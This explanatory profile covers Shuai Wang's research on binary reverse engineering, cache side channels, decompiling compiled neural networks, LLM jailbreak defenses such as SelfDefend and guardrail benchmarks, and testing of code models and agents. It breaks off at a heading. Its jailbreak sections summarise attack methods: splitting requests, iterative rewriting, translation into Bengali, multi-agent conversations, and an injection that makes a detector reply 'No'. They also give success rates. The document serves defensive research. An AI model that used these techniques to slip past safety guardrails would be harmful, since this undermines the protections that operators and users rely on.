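# Shuai Wang's research on jailbreak defenses and software testing of language models

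## Who is Shuai Wang, and what is his research background?

Shuai Wang is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who works on the security of software and AI systems. His research most directly related to AI safety is on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it was trained to withhold. Wang co-authored SelfDefend, a defense in which a second model inspects each request while the first model answers it. SelfDefend is a guardrail, a component outside the model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Researchers commonly score guardrails by attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Studies define success differently, so rates from two papers are often not comparable.

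Wang began studying jailbreaks late in his career. For years he mainly studied how to reverse-engineer compiled programs, how they leak secrets, and how to test the compilers that produce them. His group then applied much the same methods to neural networks.

Wang earned his bachelor's degree at Peking University and his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, where Dinghao Wu supervised his dissertation. He was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2019, joined HKUST as an assistant professor in 2019, and is now a tenured associate professor, according to his HKUST homepage. Students and colleagues lead most of the papers. Zhibo Liu and Yuanyuan Yuan, two of his first three doctoral students at HKUST, are first authors on three of the studies described below.

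He writes on his homepage that his group wants to "mitigate security risks across the computation stack", from a model's algorithms to the systems that run it. In that description, he does not say whether he thinks advanced AI might escape human control. He mentions speaking at the Hong Kong CyberSecurity Summit, without giving a title or topic, and in two Hong Kong Police Force series. He is also one of fifteen authors of a 2026 position paper, but it is about the need for more rigorous and reproducible code benchmarks, the standard tests of how well models write software. The best evidence of his views on AI risk is therefore his account of his own research and the papers he has co-authored, though co-authored papers are weak evidence of any one person's opinions (SelfDefend alone has ten authors).

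### Taking compiled programs apart

Most software reaches its users in compiled form, after a compiler has translated the source code into machine instructions and discarded most of what made it readable. Anyone who wants to add a security check to an old program without its source code must work on those instructions directly. A disassembler turns them into assembly language, a text version that a specialist can read. In *Reassembleable Disassembling* (2015), Wang, Wang and Wu presented Uroboros, a tool that automatically produces assembly code that can be built into a working program again. None of the existing tools they surveyed could do this, even for small, simple programs.

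The difficulty is telling an address from an ordinary number. If an instruction contains the value 0xc0 (192 in decimal), it may mean the quantity 192 or the place in memory where the program keeps a variable. The difference does not matter while the program stays unchanged. Once somebody inserts new code, the variable moves, and an instruction that still points to 0xc0 fetches the wrong data. To prevent this, the disassembler has to replace every address with a name, so that the correct location can be filled in during rebuilding, and leave every ordinary number alone. Compiled programs normally carry no labels to separate the two, and a single mistake can break the rebuilt program.

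Uroboros uses a set of rules and up to three assumptions to distinguish addresses from ordinary numbers. One assumption is that the program's data keeps its original starting position. Wang and his co-authors tested Uroboros on 32-bit and 64-bit versions of 122 C programs, 244 in all. With all three assumptions enabled, 243 of the rebuilt programs passed their functional tests. The exception was the 32-bit version of gobmk, a program with very large data sections, in which a few pieces of plain data happened to equal the starting address of a function. The rebuilt 32-bit programs ran about 0.3% to 0.5% slower on average, depending on the collection of programs.

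The 64-bit version of gobmk also contained a wrongly labeled number, but it passed because the tests never reached the fault. Wang and his co-authors found the error only by comparing their labels with the linker's own records. They also drew their rules from a study of 244 binaries, evidently the same set they tested on, so the near-perfect score is weaker evidence about other programs. The method covered C but not yet C++, excluded deliberately obscured code, and took the starting addresses of functions as given.

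In his dissertation, *Advanced Reverse Engineering Techniques for Binary Code Security Retrofitting and Analysis* (2018), Wang extended Uroboros into a general platform for modifying compiled programs. Another team's system for patching compiled programs, *Ramblr* (2017), builds directly on Uroboros. A later study, *Reassembly is Hard*, introduced a tool for finding errors in existing reassemblers, so reassembly was still an open problem well after 2015.

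### Secrets that leak through the cache

A side channel leaks a program's secrets through running time, power consumption, memory use or some other physical trace of the computation, even when the program's output is correct. Wang's work on side channels concentrates on the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The cache holds data in blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes each, and fetching data that is not in the cache can take hundreds of processor cycles longer. Someone who shares a machine with the victim, as customers of a cloud service do, may be able to work out from these delays which lines the victim's program used. If the program's choice of lines depends on an encryption key, the delays reveal information about the key.

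Programmers find these dependencies hard to see in their own code. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *CacheD* (2017), turned the search into a mathematical question. CacheD records one run of a program and treats the secret as an unknown, k. For each access to memory it works out the address as a formula, F(k). It then asks a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, whether two secrets k and k′ exist such that

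(F(k) ≫ 6 ≠ F(k′) ≫ 6) ∧ C

The shift by six bits discards the position within a 64-byte line, so the inequality holds only if the two secrets lead to different lines. C stands for all the branch conditions on the program's path up to that point, which rules out secrets that would have sent it down another path. In a toy example from the paper, a program reads a table of 128 numbers at a position that depends on the secret. The solver finds that the secrets 1 and 30 touch different lines, so the lookup leaks. A second lookup uses only the first four entries, which all sit in one line, so no pair of secrets satisfies the formula and the lookup is safe from this kind of observation.

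CacheD examined nine implementations of the encryption algorithms RSA, AES and ElGamal, with over 120 million recorded instructions, in less than 17 hours of processor time. It reported 156 vulnerable points, 84 already known and 72 new. Only four of the new points were independent of the others, and the rest mostly repeated the same leaked information further along in the program. The four were in the widely used libraries OpenSSL and Botan, and a hardware simulator confirmed that the secrets proposed by the solver led to different cache lines. A clean report from CacheD does not prove that a program is free of leaks, because the tool follows only the path taken in the recorded run.

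In *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) studied whether private photographs, recordings and text can leak through a cache, as encryption keys can. They relied on an assumption about such data called the manifold hypothesis. Very few of all possible grids of pixels look like a face, and those that do differ in a limited number of ways, such as hair style, age or skin color. A face can therefore be described as a point on a much smaller surface, the manifold, using far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels. Instead of inferring an image pixel by pixel, the researchers trained a neural network to compress a record of memory accesses into 128 numbers and generate the image from those.

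A commercial face recognition service matched more than 43% of the reconstructed faces to the person in the original photograph. Reconstructed recordings of spoken digits preserved the speaker's identity in only 23% to 29% of cases, depending on the side channel. These figures come from clean records that the researchers made with an instrumentation tool, and they assume an attacker who has already collected many examples from the same software. The researchers also ran the experiment with noisier records from a real cache attack.

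The same paper proposes a defense, perception blinding. Before handing over a private image i, the user mixes it with a mask, for instance somebody else's face:

i_blinded = α·i + β·i_mask, with α + β = 1 and β much larger than α

The software processes the mixture. The user knows what the software outputs for the mask alone, so they subtract the mask's contribution and scale up the rest. An eavesdropper who tries to reconstruct the input gets something close to the mask. In the tests, this prevented reconstruction of the original input with little overhead, but the subtraction is exact only if the software's output for a weighted sum of inputs equals the same weighted sum of its outputs for each input.

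CacheD gave developers a list of leaks but no way to tell which ones mattered. *CacheQL* (Yuan, Liu and Wang, 2022) measures leaks in bits, using mutual information, which is how much an observer's uncertainty about the secret shrinks after seeing the trace of cache accesses. It estimates this by training a neural network to judge whether a given trace belongs to a given secret. For an implementation of AES with a 128-bit key, CacheQL reported a leak of 128.0 bits, the entire key. An earlier tool had reported 413.6 bits, more than the key contains, because it added up overlapping leaks.

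CacheQL locates the leaks using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, to the groups they could join. Here the players are the records in the trace and the payoff is the leaked information. In the AES case, CacheQL attributed 8 bits to each of 16 table lookups, and a manual check confirmed that all 16 depended on the key.

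CacheQL found hundreds of new leak sites in then-current versions of OpenSSL, MbedTLS and Libgcrypt. Many were in code that reads the key from a file and prepares it before decryption begins. CacheD and similar tools had missed these because they were too slow to analyze a whole run, so their users analyzed only the decryption step. Library developers had also focused on protecting decryption. Blinding, a standard protection that mixes random values into the computation, greatly reduced the leakage from decryption, and most of what remained came from the preparation stage. OpenSSL's developers had also fixed a leak that CacheD first identified. As with CacheD, the count of sites overstates the number of separate problems, since Yuan and colleagues did not try to separate dependent sites from independent ones. A leak measured in bits is also not necessarily a working attack, which depends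 on the hardware and on the attacker's access to it as well.

### Neural networks as compiled programs

A neural network normally runs inside a large software framework such as PyTorch. A deep learning compiler turns a description of the network into a standalone program that runs fast enough on a phone chip or an ordinary server processor. Wang's group was used to taking programs apart, so it was familiar with the questions of whether the compiler works correctly and how much of the original network can be recovered from the compiled program.

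The first question is hard to answer because testing requires an oracle, a rule that decides whether a program's output is correct, and nobody can work out by hand what numbers a network with millions of parameters should produce. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should when the input changes in a known way. For example, in a town without one-way streets, the shortest route from the station to the museum must be as long as the shortest route back. If a route planner gives two different distances, a tester knows it has a bug, even without knowing the correct distance. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning Compilers* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) brought this approach to compilers. A tester rewrites a network so that its mathematics stays the same, compiles both versions, and compares their outputs.

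Such a comparison can expose a compiler that runs smoothly but produces a subtly wrong program, which many other tools cannot do. According to *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026), earlier work on testing these compilers detects bugs mainly through crashes, and sometimes by checking whether the compiler accepts valid networks and rejects invalid ones.

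The second question is about decompilation, which recovers readable source code, or in this case a model's structure, from a compiled program. In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built BTD, a decompiler that recovers the entire network: its operations, the connections between them, their dimensions and the trained parameters. This is possible because the operations have strict mathematical definitions. Compilers may translate the same operation into very different instructions, but those instructions must compute the same function.

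BTD works in three steps. First, a trained classifier identifies the operation that each function in the compiled program performs. BTD then runs the program and tracks how data passes between operations to recover the network's structure. Finally, it derives formulas for what the instructions calculate, much as CacheD did for memory addresses, and uses them to find the dimensions and the location of the parameters. BTD needs only one valid input, which can be a meaningless picture for an image model. Extraction methods that query a model from outside need a collection of suitable inputs and usually some prior knowledge of its architecture.

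BTD recovered models from 65 executables in 60 hours. For VGG, an image recognition network with over 100 million parameters, it got fewer than 0.1% of the parameters wrong when the program was compiled with TVM, and none wrong when it was compiled with Glow. Almost all of the recovered models could be recompiled into programs that behaved exactly like the originals. Decompilers for ordinary software usually do worse, and their output is mostly for people to read. Wang's group later tried to improve that output with language models. The BTD result holds for standard compilers and x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Liu and colleagues left deliberately obscured programs to future work. Still, a company that ships a compiled model cannot rely on compilation to keep the model secret. The team also showed that a recovered model makes two known attacks easier: constructing inputs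 that fool the network and copying what it has learned.

Wang's work on side channels also extended to AI. According to HKUST, he led a project on side channels in AI infrastructure from 2023 to 2024. Yuan led a paper on stealing the input data of neural networks that run inside protected hardware, and it won a distinguished paper award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

An attacker may also want to break a model rather than read it. A hardware fault, accidental or deliberate, can flip a bit in memory, for example turning a 0 into a 1. In a compiled network, these faults can affect the network's structure as well as its parameters, because the structure is compiled into machine code. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), Yanzuo Chen, Wang and four colleagues reported that compiled networks are widely exposed to such faults and that flipping a single bit can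 be enough to ruin a network. The same six researchers presented BitShield, a defense for compiled networks, at the same security conference.

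## Can a language model guard another against jailbreaks?

A model that answers a disguised harmful request will often flag the same request when asked to inspect it. GPT-4, for example, failed to refuse 74% of prompts from DrAttack, a method that splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. A second copy of GPT-4, asked only to look for harmful content, missed 5% of them. In *SelfDefend*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build a defense. Xunguang Wang is the first author, and Shuai Wang is one of the two corresponding authors.

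### How SelfDefend works

SelfDefend borrows its design from the shadow stack, a protection for ordinary programs. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards in a region of memory called the stack. An attacker who overflows a nearby piece of memory can overwrite that address and send the program to code of their choosing. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the address elsewhere, so the two can be compared before the program resumes. SelfDefend similarly runs a second model, the shadow model, alongside the target model that answers the user. The analogy is loose because the shadow model makes a judgment that can be wrong, rather than checking that two addresses are identical.

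SelfDefend sends each request to the target model and the shadow model at once. The target model starts generating its answer as usual, but SelfDefend holds the answer back while the shadow model checks the request using a detection prompt. If the shadow model outputs "No", meaning it found nothing harmful, SelfDefend releases the answer. Otherwise, the shadow model outputs the harmful part of the request, and the user gets a refusal that includes it.

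There are two detection prompts. With the direct prompt, the model copies out any part of the text that might violate safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak. With the intent prompt, which includes two worked examples, the model summarizes in one sentence what the user really wants, then judges that summary. The intent prompt suits weaker models, as well as attacks like DrAttack, where no single part of the text looks harmful. GPT-3.5 missed 96% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, when it used the direct prompt, compared with 35% when it used the intent prompt.

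Running the models in parallel keeps the delay small. The shadow model writes little for a harmless request, so it usually finishes before the target model does. Wang and colleagues tested both prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in three of the four combinations more than 95% of ordinary requests took no extra time. These figures appear to compare the time to a complete answer. Someone who reads the answer as it appears still has to wait for the shadow model's "No" before seeing the first word, and the operator has to run a second model on every request.

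### When both models fail on the same prompts

The direct prompt reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4 across ten attack methods from 31.5% to 5.0%. GPT-4 answered slightly fewer everyday instructions with SelfDefend, 94.6% of 805 compared with 97.3% without it.

Two of the attacks show that the two layers' failures can be far from independent, so this result may not come simply from each layer catching what the other misses. If the failures were independent, the chance of both layers failing would be the product of their separate failure rates.

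| Attack on GPT-4 | Target model alone | Shadow model alone | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| MultiJail | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target model's replies. Of 100 PAIR prompts, 11 got past the shadow model, and the safety training of the target model, GPT-4, stopped only one of those. MultiJail translates harmful questions into other languages, in this test Bengali. About 45 of its 315 questions got past the shadow model, but only about 4 of those drew a harmful answer. The shadow model was weaker than the target model on this test, but adding it still cut the number of successful attacks from about 24 to about 4.

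A second layer helps to the extent that it fails on different prompts from the first, which its own failure rate does not show. Both layers in this test were GPT-4, and a disguise that PAIR refined against one copy could well work on another. But the two rows also use different scoring. A PAIR prompt counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase such as "I can't assist", while for MultiJail a GPT-4 judge decided whether the reply was harmful. Some of the ten PAIR successes may therefore have been useless answers.

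### A cheaper detector

GPT-4 was expensive to run on every request, and other companies may not want to send their users' messages to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, Llama-2-7b, to imitate GPT-4. In 2022, Anthropic had published a dataset of 38,961 conversations in which people tried to provoke AI assistants into harmful answers. Wang and colleagues ran the opening message of each conversation through GPT-4 with both detection prompts and used its replies as training labels. This produced two detectors, one for each prompt.

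The detectors were trained only on English text. The direct version missed about 75% of the Bengali questions, and the intent version missed about 58%. With Mistral 7B as the target model, the intent version still cut the share of questions that got a harmful answer from 27.6% to 14.0%.

The direct version added an average delay of 0.03 seconds and the intent version 0.08, compared with 0.51 for Llama Guard, a detector from Meta that runs before the target model starts. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense, succeeded 0% to 32% of the time, depending on the attack and the detector. The team also tried a prompt injection that added text to a harmful request to make the detector reply "No". It worked in 21% of cases against the direct version and 17% against the intent version. Wang and colleagues consider these rates low, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

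### SelfDefend among the guardrails

Wang and colleagues concluded that SelfDefend's architecture "should be preferred over the guardrail approach". They argued that a guardrail judges content without using the target model's own safety training, whereas SelfDefend combines such judgment with that training. In their tests against seven other defenses, SelfDefend did best in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and target model.

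That count favors SelfDefend, which got credit when the target model refused an attack that the detector had missed. For a rival detector such as Llama Guard, every missed prompt counted as a successful attack, even if the target model would have refused it. The paper also compares the detectors alone, which is fairer. SelfDefend's lead is smaller in that comparison. Its intent version missed 18.4% of attacks on average, while Llama Guard 3 missed 26.3%.

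The group's next comparison dropped the distinction. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, listed SelfDefend as one guardrail among many. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.) Xunguang Wang is again the first author. The survey classifies guardrails by six properties:

- **Stage:** whether the guardrail acts before the target model answers, while it is computing, or afterwards.
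- **Technique:** whether it relies on fixed rules, a statistical model or another language model.
- **Granularity:** whether it examines individual words, a whole request or answer, or the conversation.
- **Reactiveness:** whether it only inspects the text or also alters it, for instance by scrambling characters to break an attack.
- **Applicability:** whether it works without access to the target model's internals.
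- **Explainability:** whether it gives reasons for its decisions.

SelfDefend acts before the answer, uses a language model, leaves the text unaltered, needs no access to the internals and gives reasons.

The comparison scores guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Security covers the ASR of the whole system and the share of attacks that the guardrail alone lets past. Efficiency covers the delay and graphics memory that the guardrail adds. Utility is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. A GPT-4o judge rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

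The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. GuardReasoner reasons step by step before it judges a request or an answer. Gradient Cuff checks the target model's internal calculations for signs of an attack. X-Teaming is an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the target model's replies.

| Guardrail | Average ASR, nine attacks | Share past the guardrail alone | ASR of X-Teaming |
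|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | – | 0.91 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 0.160 | 0.425 | 0.97 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 0.150 | 0.361 | 0.94 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.148 | 0.269 | 0.64 |
| GuardReasoner (on requests) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.92 |

SelfDefend performs nearly as well as the best guardrail in this comparison and adds far less delay, but it does not beat other guardrails in general. The differences are larger when the target model is easier to jailbreak. For example, the average attack success rate against Vicuna-13b was 0.649 without a guardrail, 0.199 with SelfDefend's intent version and 0.156 with GuardReasoner.

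In one test, two layers failed almost independently. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts shared online, Llama-3-8B failed on 7.8% and the intent detector missed 28.5%. Both failed on 2.2%, which is the product of the two rates. The detector and the target were different models this time, which may have helped, but the prompts were also a different kind from PAIR's.

False positives are SelfDefend's main weakness. The direct version blocked 22.1% of 1,000 harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful, the highest rate of any guardrail tested. The original *SelfDefend* tests did not reveal this because they used everyday instructions, few of which look suspicious. A service for doctors, security engineers or crime novelists would get many more borderline requests than those tests included.

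Wang and colleagues also combined the five measures into a single score with equal weights. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, came first although it let about 60% of attacks through. SelfDefend's intent version came third. GuardReasoner's request-checking version had the lowest attack success rate but came last because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Such a ranking depends mostly on the weights, and an operator worried about serious misuse would weight security much more heavily.

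No guardrail worked well against X-Teaming, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including some that check the target model's answers as well as the user's requests. Its success rates were slightly higher against SelfDefend than with no guardrail, probably by chance, since the attack started afresh against each system and had only 100 goals. Gradient Cuff limited the success rate to 64% on Llama-3-8B, but the rate was 93% on Vicuna-13b.

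### What counts as a successful jailbreak

All these rates depend on how researchers decide whether a jailbreak has worked. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and found that most searched the answers for keywords, typically counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. They found keyword search to be the most error-prone method. Gibberish counts as a success, and a detailed harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" may count as a refusal.

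GuidedBench replaces the keywords with a checklist for each question. It has 200 harmful questions, mostly reworked from six older datasets. All the companies' models in the study refuse 180 of them when someone asks plainly, and the other 20 cover topics, such as financial advice, that only some of the models refuse. Each question comes with a few scoring points, 4.3 on average. A point is either something specific that a useful answer would have to name or a step that it would have to explain. A judge model checks which points the answer contains, and the score is

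S(answer) = points found / points on the checklist

ASR = average of S over all questions

AutoDAN had the highest average success rate, at 29.45%. That average covers only two Llama models, because AutoDAN needs access to a model's internals. Some jailbreak methods had scored more than 90% on earlier benchmarks.

However, the older figure is the share of questions on which an attack succeeded, while the new one is an average of partial scores. An attack that obtains 30% of the required details on every question would score 30% on GuidedBench, but 100% under a judge that counts any harmful detail as a success. Huang and colleagues also scored only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer, which could lower the scores of long answers. The drop from 90% to 30% therefore reflects both corrected errors and a stricter definition of success.

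In a separate test that measured the errors more cleanly, the team collected answers that looked like successful jailbreaks but mostly were not. When the model had merely rephrased the question, the refusal-keyword rule wrongly counted 87.6% of answers as successes, and the checklist 5.2%. For garbled text, the rates were 74.2% and 3.6%. The researchers chose these types of failure, so the rates do not apply to jailbreak answers in general. The checklist judge also agreed well with two experts who labeled 700 answers. They agreed with the main judge model in 97.1% and 94.9% of cases, and with each other in 93.4%.

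This weakens some of the evidence for SelfDefend, which used refusal keywords to score nine of its ten attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The errors can go in either direction, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller. The results for the shadow model alone are more reliable because they depend only on whether it replied "No". Huang and colleagues also noticed that answers to MultiJail's translated questions often stray from the original harmful goal. That may be why the two copies of GPT-4 failed so independently in Bengali. The target model could give a harmless answer because it misunderstood the question, whether or not the shadow model detected the harm.

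The models are also old. The three studies tested attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small open models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The attacks' success rates are weak evidence of how often they would work on the models of late 2026.

### Using function calls as an alarm

SelfDefend needs a second model, but the group has also looked for ways to make the target model flag malicious requests itself. Wang's HKUST homepage lists a paper on this by first author Zhenlan Ji, *Function Calling as a Flexible LLM Defense Add-On*, at the software testing conference ISSTA 2026. In *Digging Into the Internal*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested function calling as a way to detect such requests.

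Function calling normally lets a model use outside software. A developer describes the available functions, and the model writes a structured command to call one. Ji and colleagues instead described functions that stood for forbidden kinds of request, such as fraud or writing malware. If the model calls one of them, the surrounding software can recognize the command and block the request.

They compared this with giving the model the same rules as ordinary written instructions. With function calling, Llama-3.1-70B detected 98.3% of jailbreak prompts, up from 81.3% with written instructions. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 135% across four models, but nearly all of that comes from Hermes-3-8B, whose detection rate rose from 14.4% to 84.9%. The other three improved by 14% to 21%.

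The models that caught the most jailbreaks also lost the most usefulness. Llama-3.1-8B caught 99.4% of the jailbreaks, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Written instructions had already cut it to 0.22. Ji and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are especially sensitive to possible threats and that better-designed functions would help. The forbidden categories also included legal opinions and health consultation, which overlap with subjects in the test. The scores of Hermes-3-8B and Mistral-22B barely fell, but Mistral-22B caught only 68.2% of the jailbreaks.

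Function calling gives attackers another way to jailbreak a model. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a study by another group, cites earlier work in which malicious prompts jailbroke function-calling models more than 90% of the time. Its own tests of existing defenses found high false positive rates, and no defense protected against every type of attack.

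## How can a model be tested when the right answer is not known?

Metamorphic testing, which Wang's group used on deep learning compilers, also works on the models themselves. Replacing a man's name with a woman's in a job application should not change how a text model rates it, and adding a parked car to a photograph should not stop an image detector from finding the pedestrians. The group published a paper on each kind of test in 2020, according to Wang's HKUST homepage. Pingchuan Ma led the text paper, *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*, which also covers repair. Wang and Zhendong Su wrote the image paper, *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*.

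Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. One common measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. It is analogous to the share of a program's code that its tests run. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), by Yuan, Pang and Wang, proposed a criterion based on how neurons' outputs are distributed in each layer. However many inputs are tested, the network may still fail on the next one. A robustness certificate can rule out such failures within limits, by proving that the network's answer stays the same across a whole range of changes to the input. Yuan, Wang and Su worked on such proofs in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023).

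### Finding the odd completion

Code completion, in which a programmer types the start of a function and a model suggests the rest, is harder to check than image recognition. A function can be completed correctly in many ways, so a suggestion that differs from the original code may be just as good. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares a system's suggestions with one another.

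Their tool, CCTest, rewrites the start of the function in up to nine ways that should make little difference to a programmer. It may rename a variable, write a = a + b instead of a += b, add a condition that is always true, or insert code that never runs. The completions should then be similar. CCTest compares each pair character by character and flags any completion that is unusually different from the others. In one case, Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, finished a function almost as its author had. When CCTest gave a local variable a generic name, Copilot instead wrote a series of lines that set localvar4, localvar5 and so on to zero.

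Li and colleagues ran 182,464 tests on eight systems. The number of errors they found depends heavily on how unusual a completion must be to count as one. On the loosest of five settings, CCTest flagged 93% of completions, but only 27% of the flagged completions the researchers inspected were real errors. On the strictest setting, it flagged 33,540 completions, or 18%, and 86% of those inspected were real errors. Copilot did best, with 11% flagged. An error here is a completion that is inconsistent with the others, and its code is not necessarily wrong. If all the completions contain the same bug, CCTest misses it.

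CCTest can also repair the output without retraining the model. It discards the outliers and returns a completion whose similarity to the others is about average. This made the results more similar to the original authors' code, by a relative 40% on one measure and 67% on another. Li and colleagues had rejected similarity to that code as too strict a standard for finding errors. Better evidence comes from a blind comparison in which twelve experts rated the original completions 2.3 out of 5 on average and the repaired ones 3.2. The repair is far too slow to use while typing, because completing all the variants of one function took about 82 seconds of processor time on a server with four graphics cards.

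### Checking an agent's plan

An LLM agent plans a series of steps and calls software tools to carry them out. A mistake in the order can be serious, for instance if the agent is running a chemical synthesis and has already used up the reagents. Many different plans may be acceptable, so a tester cannot compare the agent's plan with a single reference answer. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents Through Synthesized User Inputs* by generating the requests with a tool called PDoctor. PDoctor starts from formal rules about the order of tasks and turns them into English, so the exact requirements for a correct plan are always known.

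PDoctor builds each request in a small formal language. Each sentence has slots for tasks and for ordering words such as "before", "after" or "precedes", each of which stands for a comparison. For example, "Network diagnosis comes after network status check" becomes a₁ > a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the positions of the two tasks in the plan. PDoctor fills the slots with varied wording and everyday activities from one of 50 occupations.

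Randomly generated sentences can contradict each other, so after writing each one, PDoctor passes all the rules so far to Z3, a constraint solver like the one CacheD used to find leaks. If no order of tasks satisfies them all, PDoctor drops the new sentence and tries another. Every finished request therefore has at least one correct plan, and an agent cannot fail because the request was impossible.

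The agent then receives the request and one tool for each task. Each tool is a mock-up with a realistic name and description. When the agent calls a tool, the tool only logs the task's number and replies that the task is done. PDoctor reads the plan from the log, so it doesn't have to interpret the agent's own account of what it did.

Suppose a request covers a status check (a₁), a speed test (a₂) and a server restart (a₃), and says that the speed test comes after the status check and that the restart happens before the speed test. The rules are

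a₁ < a₂ and a₂ > a₃

If the agent checks the status, restarts the server and then tests the speed, the log records a₁ = 1, a₃ = 2 and a₂ = 3. Both rules hold, because 1 < 3 and 3 > 2. Restarting the server first and checking the status second is also correct. If the agent goes through the tasks in numerical order, a₂ is 2 and a₃ is 3, so the second rule fails. Only two of the six possible orders are correct, so an agent that chose at random would pass a third of the time.

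Ji and colleagues tested three ways of building an agent. ReAct uses written instructions and examples to make the model alternate between reasoning and calling tools. OpenAI Tools and OpenAI Assistants rely on function calling, which OpenAI trained its models to do. Each agent had an hour to work through random requests, each with three to five tasks. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment where the number of tasks per request varied more widely.

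| Agent | Requests | Wrong plans | Errors that were wrong order | Errors that were skipped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-3.5 | 843 | 61.6% | 90.7% | 8.3% |
| OpenAI Tools, GPT-3.5 | 1,168 | 54.4% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Assistants, GPT-3.5 | 327 | 54.7% | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| ReAct, GPT-4 | 160 | 29.4% | 98.7% | 0% |
| OpenAI Tools, GPT-4 | 144 | 22.2% | 98.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI Assistants, GPT-4 | 111 | 36.0% | 98.3% | 0.1% |

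Almost all the errors were tasks in the wrong order. The rest were skipped tasks, mostly by ReAct with GPT-3.5, and a few failed tool calls. No agent ran out of time. The model mattered more than the framework. The ranking of the GPT-4 agents is uncertain because each handled so few requests. Performance fell steadily as the number of tasks increased. Ji and colleagues set the limit of an agent's ability at the number of tasks where it got fewer than 20% of plans right. They put this limit at four tasks for GPT-3.5 and eight for GPT-4.

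To find out why plans failed, the team took 100 errors from each agent and changed the request step by step until the agent got it right. Running the same request again fixed 8% to 28% of the errors, depending on the agent. Changing individual words, with the rules unchanged, fixed another 28% to 50%. Only 4% to 13% remained after every change of wording, topic and sentence structure. The agents apparently failed because of the phrasing more often than because of the logic. But every rewording also gave the agent another attempt, so some of these fixes may have been luck.

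In a harder version of the test, the agent also has to give each tool a start time, and it learns how long a task takes only after running it. If the plan then proves impossible, the agent has to ask for a restart and plan again. ReAct with GPT-3.5 failed even with two tasks, and every agent reached its limit by five tasks. In one case, an agent started a two-hour hair salon task at 10:00 and then scheduled the next task for 8:00.

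These 2024 results come from models far older than those that run agents in late 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method does not depend on the model, but it is narrow by design, since every task takes a single tool call and the agent never has to break a large goal into steps. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tasks have no natural order. If they did, a random rule could tell an agent to serve a meal before cooking it, and an agent that put the cooking first would be marked wrong.

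### When an agent succeeds by accident

PDoctor checks the order in which an agent acts. Robots and other agents that move around also have to judge where things are, and they can reach their goal even when they judge badly. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1.7-meter-tall agent that estimates that a two-meter-high doorway is 1.8 meters high. The agent still fits through, so a test that checks only whether it reached the next room records a success.

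MetaSpace tests an agent without measurements of the room or an answer key. It asks the agent about its surroundings at points along its route and checks whether the answers are consistent. If the agent reports that the table is east of the door and the door is east of the window, it should also report that the table is east of the window. Other checks use geometry, such as the rule that the direct distance between two places cannot be longer than a detour through a third. Xu and colleagues wrote these rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, which finds contradictions automatically.

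The researchers ran 30,300 test cases on six agents and found 90,422 errors. The agents scored 0.44 to 0.52 on average, compared with 0.96 for people. The agents did worst on direction, with scores below 0.38, while most scores for distance and size were above 0.5. Asking the agents to reason step by step helped little, but prompting them to use a mental map of the space looked more promising in early tests.

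As with CCTest, answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, an agent that swapped east and west every time would satisfy the rule about the table and the window. PDoctor avoids this problem because it writes the requests and so has the rules from the start, but this also means it cannot test an agent on requests from real users.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

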